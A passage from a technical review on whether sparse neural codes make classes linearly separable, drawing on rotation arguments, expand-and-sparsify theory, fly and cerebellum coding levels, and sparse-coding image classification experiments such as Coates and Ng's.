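A rotation changes the sparsity and leaves the geometry alone. Take the t = 0 code and multiply it by half of a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, a matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to one another:

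½ ×
| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The codes become:

| Input | Class | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| (−1, −1) | A | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

Every entry is now non-zero, and Hoyer's measure has fallen from 1 to 0. The fourth number is 1 for both As and −1 for both Bs, so a boundary where that number is zero still separates the classes with a margin of 1.

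The same reasoning works for codes of any size. Suppose the weights w and constant b separate a set of codes a, and let M be any invertible matrix. The weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw give the new code Ma the same weighted sum that w gave a, so each input stays on the same side of the boundary. Invertible linear maps therefore preserve linear separability. If M is a rotation, the weights also keep their length, so every example keeps its distance from the boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies a similarity transform, which preserves separability and relative margins, before fitting support vector machines to test whether pairs of concepts are separable.

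Rotating the points of a sparse code can make it dense, because sparsity depends on the choice of axes. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between the points, so classes that were linearly separable remain so. For every sparse code that separates some classes, there is therefore a dense code of the same width that separates them equally well, which means that sparsity itself cannot be what makes classes linearly separable.

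This leaves open whether the procedures that produce sparse codes also tend to produce separable ones. A ReLU that never receives a negative total is a linear function, so a ReLU layer whose units never output zero cannot separate classes that were linearly inseparable in its input. Separating them requires some zeros, but only as a by-product of the non-linearity. A linear classifier would do equally well if a rotation of the layer's output then removed all the zeros.

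### Learners for which the axes matter

A good objection to the rotation argument is that it assumes a learner that treats all directions alike, and some learners do not. A classifier that prefers to use few features may learn more easily from one set of axes than from another, even though a separating boundary exists in both.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, worked out how much this can matter by comparing two versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, that differ in how they penalise large weights. One uses an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The other uses an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, which depends only on the length of the weight vector and so is unaffected by rotation. Both penalties apply to the classifier's weights, not to the activations it takes as input.

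Ng proved that when only a few of n features matter, the number of training examples needed with L1 regularisation grows with the logarithm of n. He also proved that for any learner whose predictions stay the same when all the data are rotated, there is a problem that requires a number of examples at least proportional to n, even though the label depends only on whether a single feature exceeds a threshold.

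Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners includes the perceptron, logistic regression with an L2 penalty or no penalty, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from symmetrically distributed random starting weights. Learners that are not rotation-invariant include L1-penalised logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision trees that split on one feature at a time.

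In his experiments with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 version's error stayed very low even with 1,000 features, while the L2 version's error quickly approached the 50% expected by chance. The L1 version was also clearly better with three relevant features, and when the features' relevance decreased exponentially from one to the next.

The axes of a code can thus greatly affect how many examples a learner needs. But Ng drew his inputs from a multivariate normal distribution, so practically every feature of every input was non-zero. The L1 version did well because few features were relevant to the label, not because activations were sparse.

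A sparse code can even require a more complex classifier than a dense one. In the XOR example, a classifier on the sparse code that outputs 1 for A and −1 for B needs the weights ½, −½, −½ and ½, whose absolute values add up to 2. On the dense, rotated code, it needs one weight of 1 and three of zero, so its L1 penalty is lower. A decision tree needs two splits on the sparse code but only one on the rotated code, on the fourth number.

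A different task would reverse the advantage. To pick out the input (1, 1) from the other three, a classifier needs one unit of the sparse code but at least two of the dense one. For learners of this kind, and for probes limited to a few features, it matters most whether individual units line up with the classes. Units in sparse codes may do so more often than units in dense codes, but that depends on the data and on how the network learned the code.

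### Random expansion and the top k units

Some of the most precise theory about sparse codes comes from models of the fruit fly's sense of smell. The fly maps a signal of about 50 dimensions to roughly 2,000 neurons, called Kenyon cells, through connections that look random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5%. Researchers call the mathematical version of this circuit expand-and-sparsify. It multiplies a d-dimensional input by a random matrix with m rows, where m is much larger than d, then sets the k largest results to 1 and the rest to 0.

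Dasgupta and Tosh (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, studied what a linear function of such a code can compute. In two dimensions, for example, suppose the inputs lie on a circle and the matrix contains 100 random directions, of which the ten closest to the input become active. Each unit then responds to an arc of roughly 36 degrees around its own direction. A linear function can approximate a function f of the input by giving each unit a weight equal to the average of f over its arc, then averaging the weights of the ten active units. This average uses only values of f from within about 36 degrees of the input, so it is close to f if f changes slowly. With 1,000 directions and still ten active units, the arcs shrink to about 3.6 degrees and the approximation improves.

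For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, a linear function of the code differs from f by no more than

c λ (4k/m)^(1/(d−1))

at any input. Here λ is the fastest rate at which f changes, and c depends only on d. The theorem also requires k to be at least a constant times d log m + log(1/δ).

Suppose that every member of class A is at least a distance γ from every member of class B. Then some function is at least 1 on A, at most −1 on B, and changes at a rate of at most 2/γ. If a linear function of the code approximates this function with an error below 1, it has the right sign for every possible member of both classes, including those outside the training set. This is stronger than Cover's separability, which concerns a finite set of points.

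Keeping the top k is the only non-linear step in the construction. Without it, any linear function of the code would also be a linear function of the input. The ratio k/m also sets the size of the region to which each unit responds. Reducing k at a fixed width shrinks these regions and lowers the limit on the error, until k reaches the minimum that the theorem allows. Sparsity therefore contributes in this construction by making each unit's response local. Sinha (2024), in *Non-parametric classification via expand-and-sparsify representation*, showed that a classifier built on such a code amounts to a locally weighted average, in which nearby training examples determine the label.

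But this requires an enormous number of units. At a fixed k, halving the limit on the error takes 2^(d−1) times as many units, or 512 times as many for ten-dimensional inputs. The top-k rule does even worse when the data occupy only a small part of the space. Dasgupta and Tosh proved that if the inputs lie on a circle inside a high-dimensional sphere, most units never become active. Giving each unit its own threshold, so that it fires for a fraction k/m of the inputs, avoids this problem. Drawing the random directions from the region where the data lie also avoids it, and then the limit on the error no longer depends on d, and k can be as small as one likes. Random expansion also amplifies noise in the input, more so for sparser codes, according to *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*.

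These theorems set an upper limit on the error of sparse codes but don't show that dense codes do worse. Random ReLU layers can also separate whole classes, without any constraint on how many units are active. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, with high probability after one random ReLU layer with random biases, for each point in one class, some hyperplane separates it from the entire other class. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) proves that two such layers can separate entire classes, including some unbounded ones, with a positive margin, as long as a finite number of suitable convex regions cover them.

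These proofs still rely partly on zeros. One step in the 2021 paper builds a separating hyperplane by giving equal weight to all the units that are silent for every member of one class, and no weight to the rest. This requires units that are silent for a whole class, but it does not require that few units be active for any one input. A single unit that was silent for one class and active for every member of the other would be enough to separate the two.

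### Sparse and dense layers of equal width

The theory does not settle whether sparse or dense layers of the same width classify better in practice. Asghari, Ram and Sinha tested this on 73 tabular classification tasks in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026). Their networks had a single hidden layer, between 1 and 256 times as wide as the input, followed by a linear classifier. They trained the hidden layer and classifier together and compared top-k layers, in which at most 10% of units were active, with ordinary ReLU layers of the same width.

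Asghari and colleagues found no significant difference in test accuracy between ReLU and top-k layers at any width. The median difference ranged from 0.22 percentage points in favour of ReLU to 0.05 in favour of top-k. The ReLU layers were probably not fully dense, since Glorot and colleagues estimate that about half the units in such a layer are zero at the start of training. Even so, greatly reducing the number of active units made almost no difference to accuracy. When Asghari and colleagues split the tasks by type, top-k did slightly worse in three of sixteen comparisons, by 0.49 to 0.85 points.

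Width had a clearer effect, and a wide enough layer gained little from training. With top-k layers, a learned expansion beat a random one by a median of 3.0 points when the hidden layer was as wide as the input. At 256 times that width, the advantage was 0.13 points and no longer significant.

In layers at least eight times as wide as the input, the top-k networks classified the training data more accurately than the ReLU networks, by a median of 0.73 to 1.59 percentage points. Each network ends in a linear classifier, so the sparse codes made the training examples somewhat more linearly separable. Test accuracy did not improve, and the sparse networks had a larger generalisation gap.

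Asghari and colleagues had used validation data to choose the number of active units in these comparisons, but a ReLU layer has no such setting. They therefore repeated the test with fixed levels of sparsity. The table shows the median difference in test accuracy from a ReLU layer of the same width, in percentage points.

| Share of units set to zero | 4 times input width | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
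|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| 97% | −0.59 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| 99% | −2.42 | −2.00 | −0.99 | −0.35 |

The 90% level matched ReLU everywhere, while 99% was significantly worse at all four widths, though by less in wider layers. This is probably because a wider layer has more active units at the same percentage. With 50 input features, 99% sparsity leaves two active units in a layer four times as wide as the input, and 128 in a layer 256 times as wide. The number of active units grew with the width, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

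## Why the best level of sparsity depends on the task

In Asghari and colleagues' networks, 99% sparsity may have reduced accuracy for a reason besides the shortage of active units. Theory suggests that a classifier has two conflicting requirements of a code. Inputs from different classes should get different codes, so that a boundary can separate them. Inputs that differ only by noise, such as two photographs of the same cup taken a second apart, should get similar codes, so that what the classifier learns from one applies to the other. Neuroscientists call this conflict the discrimination-generalisation trade-off, and sparser codes usually improve discrimination but worsen generalisation.

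### How much two codes overlap

A layer of random units makes the conflict easy to calculate. Each unit has random Gaussian weights and switches on if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold t, which is the same for every unit. Suppose that all inputs have the same length. Across the units, the sums for two inputs then follow a bivariate normal distribution, whose correlation ρ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Of the units that are on for one input, the share that are also on for the other is

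overlap = P(z > t and z′ > t) / f

where z and z′ are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and the coding level f is P(z > t).

Unrelated inputs have ρ = 0, which makes z and z′ independent, so their overlap is f. At f = 0.5 the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Lower coding levels require numerical integration.

| | f = 0.5 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
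| Active units in common, unrelated inputs (ρ = 0) | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Active units in common, input and noisy copy (ρ = 0.9) | 86% | 64% | 54% |
| Correlation between codes, inputs with ρ = 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between codes, inputs with ρ = 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The sparser codes keep unrelated inputs further apart, but an input also has less in common with its own noisy copy.

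The first row exaggerates the benefit of sparsity. A linear classifier's bias can cancel whatever all the codes have in common, and once the average code is subtracted, unrelated inputs have uncorrelated codes at any coding level. Sparsity helps when different inputs happen to be slightly alike. In 50 dimensions, two random inputs typically have a ρ of about ±0.14, and a chance resemblance makes it harder for a classifier to give them different labels. Lowering f from 0.5 to 0.05 more than halves such resemblances, while the correlation between noisy copies falls by only about an eighth. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how noisy the inputs are and how many different inputs the classifier has to tell apart.

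### Noisy clusters

In *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) analysed neurons that combine two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, through random connections. The best coding level depended on the task, but it was close to 0.1 in all the realistic cases they examined.

A year later, in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky studied inputs that form clusters. Each cluster has a random centre, and its members are noisy versions of that centre. Each cluster belongs to the positive or the negative class. The inputs pass through an expand-and-sparsify layer with coding level f, and a linear classifier then has to classify both the centres and the members correctly.

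In *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks*, a lecture on this work, Sompolinsky measures cluster size on a scale from 0, where all members have the same code, to 1, where they are no more alike than unrelated inputs. In his example, one random layer enlarged the clusters from 0.2 to 0.6, and lower coding levels enlarged them more. The table above shows the same pattern. On this scale, a noisy copy with ρ = 0.9 starts at 0.1, and after the random layer it is at 0.29 for f = 0.5, 0.38 for f = 0.05 and 0.46 for f = 0.01. Random expansion pushes apart the members of each cluster as well as the cluster centres.

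When 100 inputs feed 1,000 units, the codes vary in all 1,000 dimensions, but more in 100 of them than in the rest. Some pairs of clusters therefore end up closer together than they would if the codes were truly random. Sparser codes reduce this excess overlap, but very sparse codes did badly in Sompolinsky's calculations, so the classifier's error is lowest at an intermediate coding level. The error rose only gently as the codes became denser than this optimum.

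In the noise-free theory of random expansion, the error keeps falling as the layer grows. With noisy inputs, it levels off above zero, so adding units beyond some width no longer helps.

The harm that input noise does to sparse codes seems to come from random weights, and a network that learns its weights can avoid much of it. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that if the connections encode the clusters themselves, a highly sparse layer reduces both the noise and the excess overlap, which makes classification easier, although the error still levels off as the layer grows. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training a network on noisy inputs makes its codes sparse, and they argue that sparse codes are good at removing noise.

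Noise can also arise in the units that receive the code. *Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* (2011) describes a simulation of spiking neurons that had to recognise pairs of stimuli. In the sparser networks, the active cells were more selective, but the networks made unreliable decisions because these few cells sent too little input to the next neurons to overcome random background activity.

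### Counting dimensions by how much they are used

Cover's theorem depends on how many dimensions a set of codes spans, however little the codes vary along some of them. Theories of noisy codes usually weight each dimension by its share of the variance:

dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances of the codes along perpendicular directions, or more precisely the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. If the codes vary equally in 1,000 directions, the dimension is 1,000. With two directions and variances of 3 and 1, it is 1.6.

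If all codes have the same length after the average code is subtracted, the dimension equals 1 divided by the mean squared correlation between the codes of two random inputs. Smaller chance overlaps therefore mean a higher dimension. For on/off units and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 50 dimensions, the dimension of a very wide random layer is about 120 for f = 0.5 and about 880 for f = 0.05. The number of units limits the dimension, and the threshold affects how evenly the codes use the dimensions available.

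*Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues, 2017) uses the dimension of the hidden representation to study how expansion layers are wired. With a fixed total number of connections, a circuit can have many units with few inputs each, or fewer units with more inputs. In the paper's model of the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement, about four inputs per unit worked best. Real granule cells, which make up the cerebellum's expansion layer, typically have about the same number. The dimension grew with the size of the expansion layer but levelled off when the layer was about 30 times as large as its input, roughly the ratio in the real circuit.

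A high-dimensional code can still generalise poorly. An example is the code with one unit per training image, which has the highest dimension possible for that number of images.

### Sparse flies and dense cerebellums

Experiments on the fruit fly's Kenyon cells support the case for sparse codes. Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024), in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, describe experiments in which odours activated, on average, 59% of the neurons that feed the Kenyon cells but only 6% of the Kenyon cells. When researchers removed the inhibition that keeps the Kenyon cells quiet, flies became worse at learning to tell similar odours apart. Giving each Kenyon cell more inputs also increased activity and impaired this learning, which makes it less likely that the impairment was caused by some other effect of losing the inhibition.

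Parnas and colleagues also consider why the code is not even sparser. With a single Kenyon cell for each odour, a fly could encode only about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that one cell failed to respond. Some overlap between the codes for different odours is also useful, because most natural odours are mixtures that vary from one encounter to the next. The same flies can either discriminate or generalise. After one odour is paired with punishment, they avoid it when the alternative is a similar odour, but they avoid the similar odour when the alternative is an unrelated one.

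The cerebellum has the same layout on a larger scale. In the cat, about 7,000 input fibres feed the 200,000 granule cells that converge on a single output neuron. In classical theories, granule cells are sparsely active, like Kenyon cells, but recent recordings show dense activity, especially during movement. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the two circuits differ in sparsity because they learn different kinds of task.

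### Slow and fast targets

The network that Xie and colleagues studied has one hidden layer:

h = max(0, Jx − θ)

Here x contains D task variables (such as the angles of a limb's joints), J is a matrix of random Gaussian weights, and θ is a threshold shared by all units. Raising θ lowers the coding level. A linear readout learns its weights from P training examples by least squares.

In their random categorisation task, Xie and colleagues randomly assigned each of 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions to one of two classes. The test points were the training points with a little noise added. With 10,000 hidden units, the error was lowest at a coding level below 0.1, and the best level stayed below 0.1 when they changed the number of points, the noise or the number of dimensions.

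In the second family of tasks, the output varied continuously with the input. Xie and colleagues drew random functions with a length scale γ, which sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs become largely unrelated. The network had 200,000 hidden units and learned from 30 points on a sphere in three dimensions. The test points came from anywhere on the sphere, so they were not noisy copies of training points. The best coding level was much higher for slowly varying functions than for quickly varying ones, and the difference was greatest when training examples were scarce.

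To explain this, Xie and colleagues used the kernel of the layer, which measures the overlap between the codes of two inputs:

K(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′) / M

where M is the number of hidden units. It is a graded version of the overlap in the table, since a ReLU unit's activation can take any positive value. For a very wide layer and inputs of equal length, K depends only on ρ.

In the random categorisation task, this curve matters only near ρ = 0, where pairs of different training points lie, and near ρ = 1, where a training point and its noisy copies lie. Lowering the coding level greatly reduces the overlap near ρ = 0 and, if the noise is mild, reduces it only slightly near ρ = 1. When inputs have only a few dimensions, random pairs have a wide range of ρ values, so the whole curve matters.

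Xie and colleagues therefore split both the kernel and the target y into slow and fast components:

K(x, x′) = Σ λₖ ψₖ(x) ψₖ(x′)

y(x) = Σ cₖ ψₖ(x)

If the inputs lie on a circle, the components ψₖ are waves. The slowest wave rises and falls once on the way round, and faster ones do so twice, three times and so on. On a sphere in more dimensions, spherical harmonics take the place of the waves. The coefficient cₖ is the amount of component k in the target, and λₖ is the weight that the kernel gives to that component. The expected error is

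error = C₁ Σ (cₖ / (C₂ + λₖ))²

where C₁ and C₂ are the same for every component. A component that makes up much of the target adds little to the error if its λₖ is large. With only 30 examples and far more units than that, many different functions fit the training data perfectly. The λₖ determine which of them the readout picks.

To see how the coding level changes these weights, consider a simplified layer whose inputs lie on a circle. The units' preferred directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and each unit is on for inputs within an arc centred on its own direction. If the arc covers a share f of the circle, the weight λₖ of the wave with k cycles is proportional to (sin(πfk)/k)². The wave with three cycles gets only 11% of the weight of the slowest wave at f = 0.5, but 94% at f = 0.05. The dense layer therefore strongly favours slow functions, which helps if the target is slow.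 The sparse layer fits fast functions almost as easily as slow ones. This helps with a fast target, but if the target is slow, it lets the readout fit spurious fluctuations between the training points.

Xie and colleagues then simulated four tasks that animals perform.

| Task | Effect of the coding level |
|---|---|
| Predicting how a two-joint arm will move in the next 0.2 seconds | Best level much higher than for random categories |
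| Sorting odours into good and bad, as a fly does | Best level below 0.1 |
| Cancelling the signal that an electric fish senses from its own discharge | Performance levels off at relatively high coding levels |
| Adjusting the reflex that keeps the eyes steady as the head turns | Good performance over a wide range, including sparse codes |

These results agree with the sparse activity in flies and the dense activity in the cerebellum during movement. The theory also predicts that making granule cells sparser would impair smooth movement. The perturbation experiments that Xie and colleagues cite instead increased activity during discrimination tasks, where the theory favours sparse codes.

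In this model, coding levels of f and 1 − f perform similarly, so a layer with 95% of its units active should do about as well as one with 5% active. The best coding level is therefore not evidence that zeros themselves help. The circle formula gives exactly the same λₖ for f and 1 − f, apart from the constant component. In both cases, each unit singles out a small region of the input space, by being either active only there or inactive only there. The rotation argument also applies, because least squares depends only on the overlaps between codes.

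### Where natural classes fall

Classifying photographs or handwritten digits falls between a random categorisation task and a smooth one. Random categories have no relation to where the inputs lie, whereas two similar photographs usually show the same kind of thing. But class labels change abruptly at the boundary between classes, unlike the outputs of a smooth task. The new examples are also intermediate, since a new photograph of a cat differs from an old one by more than noise but is far from a random point in the space of all images.

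Suppose that class A occupies one half of the circle and class B the other, with labels of +1 and −1. The slowest wave then accounts for 81% of the variation in the labels, the wave with three cycles for 9%, and faster waves for the remaining 10%. If the classes instead alternate over six equal arcs, the wave with three cycles accounts for 81% and slower waves account for none. If the label at each of many points is decided by a coin toss, the variation is spread about evenly over slow and fast waves.

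A classification target is thus mostly slow when one simple boundary separates two classes, and faster when the classes have many intricate boundaries. By Xie and colleagues' reasoning, the best coding level for a random layer should be lower for the faster target, and the choice of level should matter less as the training set grows. Classification also tolerates more error than their continuous tasks, because only the sign of the output has to be right. In the example with two halves, a readout can miss most of the fast waves and still misclassify only inputs near the boundaries.

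This may be why Asghari and colleagues found so little difference between sparse and ordinary ReLU layers. But they trained their hidden layers, and training can adapt the kernel to the target in ways that a shared threshold cannot.

### Codes that change with learning

Recent work on hidden layers that learn puts less weight on coding level than on how the codes for different classes relate to one another. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, use digits that are either odd or even and either small or large. A linear classifier can read both properties from either of two very different codes.

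| Digit | Abstract code | High-dimensional code |
|---|---|---|
| Small, even | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Small, odd | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Large, even | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Large, odd | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Suppose a classifier learns to tell odd digits from even ones using only small digits. With the abstract code, it puts its weight on the second number, which also works for large digits. With the high-dimensional code, it learns weights for the first two units, which are both inactive for every large digit, so it performs at chance on those digits. The advantage of the high-dimensional code is that a linear classifier can learn any grouping of the four kinds of digit. For example, it can group small even digits with large odd ones, which is the XOR problem and is impossible for a linear classifier using the abstract code.

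In this example the code that generalises worse is also sparser, but sparsity and generalisation are separate properties. An abstract code can represent parity and digit size in different units or spread both over all the units. Wang and colleagues measure abstractness by whether the change from even to odd points in the same direction for small digits as for large ones, and rotating a code does not affect this measure.

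Training can provably guarantee an abstract code. The basic network in the proof has one hidden layer, learns several binary labels at once, and has a small L2 penalty on its weights. At every global minimum of the training objective, the hidden code is abstract, for ReLU units and for two broad families of other activation functions. The proof assumes that every combination of labels is equally common and that the network's outputs are exactly the properties of interest. It does not require a penalty on activations.

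As monkeys learned a task, their neural code shifted from a high-dimensional one towards an abstract one. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons in two macaques, starting with the first session of a new task. The animals saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two predicted whether a reward would follow. Early on, linear classifiers could read the colour, the shape and their XOR from the neurons' activity. By the last stage of learning, the XOR was as easy to read as before, but the colour and shape had become harder to read, as had the shape's width, which never mattered for the reward.

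Colour, shape and width define eight kinds of stimulus, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. The average accuracy over all 35 divisions fell with learning, so the code had become less useful for tasks other than the one the monkeys were learning. When Wójcik and colleagues introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule, the neurons came to represent the old and new stimuli along a common direction.

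Wójcik and colleagues also trained feedforward networks on the task with a penalty on the units' activity, and these networks learned the low-dimensional code too. In a random layer, by contrast, raising the threshold reduces activity but increases the dimension. A network that learns its weights can reduce activity by no longer encoding colour and shape separately, which leaves fewer dimensions.

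## Tests with sparse coding in image classification

Training a network to produce sparser codes usually also changes what it learns. Sparse coding avoids this problem because it learns the dictionary and encodes images in separate steps. One can fix the dictionary, encode the same images at different levels of sparsity, and train the same kind of classifier on each set of codes. Two groups of computer-vision researchers did this in 2011, and their experiments are among the cleanest tests of the causation claim.

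The accuracies in these experiments are low by current standards, because networks that learn all their layers from labelled images have long since replaced the systems tested. The differences in accuracy between codes are still informative, because little else varied.

### Dictionaries and encoders

*The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) examines whether sparse coding had been outperforming simpler methods at image recognition because it learned better dictionaries or because it produced better codes. Dictionary learning and encoding both minimised the usual objective, the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of the code, but λ could differ between the two steps.

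The soft-threshold encoder is much simpler. It takes the dot product of the input x with each of the K dictionary vectors dⱼ and turns it into two features, one for positive matches and one for negative ones:

fⱼ = max(0, dⱼ·x − α)

fⱼ₊ₖ = max(0, −dⱼ·x − α)

(The second subscript is j plus K.) These are ReLU units with a bias of −α. Coates and Ng split the sparse codes into positive and negative parts in the same way, so all encoders produced the same number of features.

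The two encoders treat similar dictionary vectors differently. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The table leaves out the negative halves of the codes, which are all zero.

| Input | Soft threshold, α = 0.1 | Sparse coding, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.7, 0.9 | 0, 0.9 |

The input (1, 0) resembles both dictionary vectors, so both soft-threshold features are active. Sparse coding uses only the first vector, because it accounts for most of the input and adding the second would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. The cosine between the two inputs is 0.8. The cosine between their features is 0.97 with the soft threshold and 0 with sparse coding. Sparse coding is therefore better at separating similar inputs, which is a disadvantage when they belong together.

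A third encoder, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), sets the number of non-zero entries directly. It adds dictionary vectors one by one, each time choosing the one that most reduces the reconstruction error, and stops after adding k vectors.

### Many dictionaries, one classifier

For their largest experiment, Coates and Ng cut 6-by-6-pixel colour patches from the CIFAR-10 photographs. They whitened the patches, which means they transformed them to vary equally in every direction. Each patch had 108 numbers, and each dictionary had 1,600 vectors. They encoded the patch at every position in an image, averaged each feature over each quarter of the image, and trained a linear support vector machine on the resulting 12,800 numbers. The table gives the cross-validation accuracy, in per cent, with the best settings for each combination.

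| Dictionary | OMP, 1 non-zero | OMP, 10 non-zeros | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 65.8 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random image patches | 70.1 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Learned by sparse coding | 70.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Learned by OMP with 1 non-zero | 71.4 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Learned by OMP with 10 non-zeros | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

The choice of encoder affected accuracy more than the choice of dictionary, as long as the dictionary was better than random numbers. With a dictionary learned by OMP with one non-zero entry, a method similar to clustering, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 78.9% depending on the encoder. With the soft-threshold encoder, a dictionary of randomly chosen patches did almost as well as any learned dictionary. Coates and Ng argue that this is because the dictionary vectors only need to cover the input space well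 enough for a few of them to lie near any given patch.

The sparsest code gave the lowest accuracy with every dictionary. In these rows, increasing the number of non-zero entries from one to ten raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points, with the same dictionary, number of features and classifier.

The soft-threshold code was probably not very sparse. After whitening, the dot product of a patch with any unit-length vector has a variance of 1. If these dot products followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.25, the value that Coates and Ng chose for random patches, would leave 80% of them non-zero. Each non-zero dot product activates one of its two features, so about 40% of the features would be active. Without a threshold, the share of active features would be 50%. The true share is likely to be somewhat lower than 40%, because natural images produce many dot products close to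 zero.

Even so, adding a threshold raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1% with random patches and from 70.5% to 73.2% with random numbers. This gives some support to the causation claim, since the threshold changed only the encoder. But the results also suggest that the best code on CIFAR-10 was only a little sparser than that of an ordinary ReLU layer.

On the official test images, a system that used random patches and a soft threshold reached 79.1%, against 78.8% for one that used sparse coding for both steps. Enlarging the dictionary brought a bigger improvement. With a soft threshold, going from 1,600 vectors to 6,000 raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.5%, the best known result on CIFAR-10 at the time.

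On NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, sparse coding beat the soft threshold by 0.6 to 1.6 points with each of four dictionaries, and reached 95.0% accuracy with random patches. Sparse coding took more than seven hours to encode the images on 40 processor cores, while the soft threshold took one hour. Coates and Ng trained on 58,320 labelled NORB images, so a shortage of labels does not explain the difference in accuracy.

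### The soft threshold as unfinished sparse coding

The two encoders are more closely related than they look. Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, proved that the soft threshold is the first step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding with non-negative codes. The algorithm minimises

½‖Wz − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with every entry of z at least 0

where W is the dictionary and z the code. It repeats two operations. It first moves the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest, which turns z into z − Wᵀ(Wz − x) for a step of size 1. It then subtracts λ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero. If z starts at zero, the first operation gives Wᵀx, the list of dot products. The second turns each entry into

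max(0, wₖ·x − λ)

which is the soft threshold with α = λ. Including the negative of every dictionary vector in W gives the split version that Coates and Ng used. The competition between similar vectors begins only with the second step, when the algorithm first takes into account what the code already explains.

Denil then tested whether further steps help, using 1,600 vectors from a clustering algorithm. One-step codes gave the best classification on CIFAR-10, at about 77.5%, and the worst reconstruction. Two of the algorithms he tried classified less accurately after many steps than after one. The comparison is unfair to full sparse coding, because he had chosen λ to suit the one-step codes. Coates and Ng tuned each encoder separately and found little difference between them on this dataset. But Denil's results show that a code can reconstruct its input badly and still be good for classification.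 Sparse autoencoders, including those for language models, also encode in a single pass, without repeated optimisation.

### Convolution without a sparsity penalty

Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit reached a more negative conclusion in the same year in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* They encoded each greyscale image as a whole, using a dictionary of small filters, whereas Coates and Ng had encoded each patch separately. One encoder was plain convolution, which slides each filter across the image and records the dot product at every position. The other started from the same filters and minimised the reconstruction error of the whole image plus an L1 penalty.

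They then separated positive from negative values, pooled neighbouring positions and trained a support vector machine. Whether the filters were learned, handcrafted or random, plain convolution did at least as well as sparse encoding on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object.

They also added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.14 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

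| Encoder | Non-zeros, weak noise | Accuracy, weak noise | Non-zeros, strong noise | Accuracy, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 100% | 69.44% | 100% | 60.30% |
| Sparse, λ = 0.0001 | 83% | 68.66% | 88% | 61.89% |
| Sparse, λ = 0.0005 | 58% | 67.07% | 69% | 63.54% |
| Sparse, λ = 0.001 | 43% | 64.54% | 55% | 63.28% |
| Sparse, λ = 0.005 | 11% | 54.37% | 17% | 59.94% |

With weak noise, accuracy fell steadily as the code became sparser, and was down 15 points when 11% of the entries were non-zero. With strong noise, moderate sparsity raised accuracy by up to 3.2 points, which fits Bricken and colleagues' argument that sparse codes are good at removing noise. But the best code still had 69% of its entries non-zero, and the sparsest one did slightly worse than convolution.

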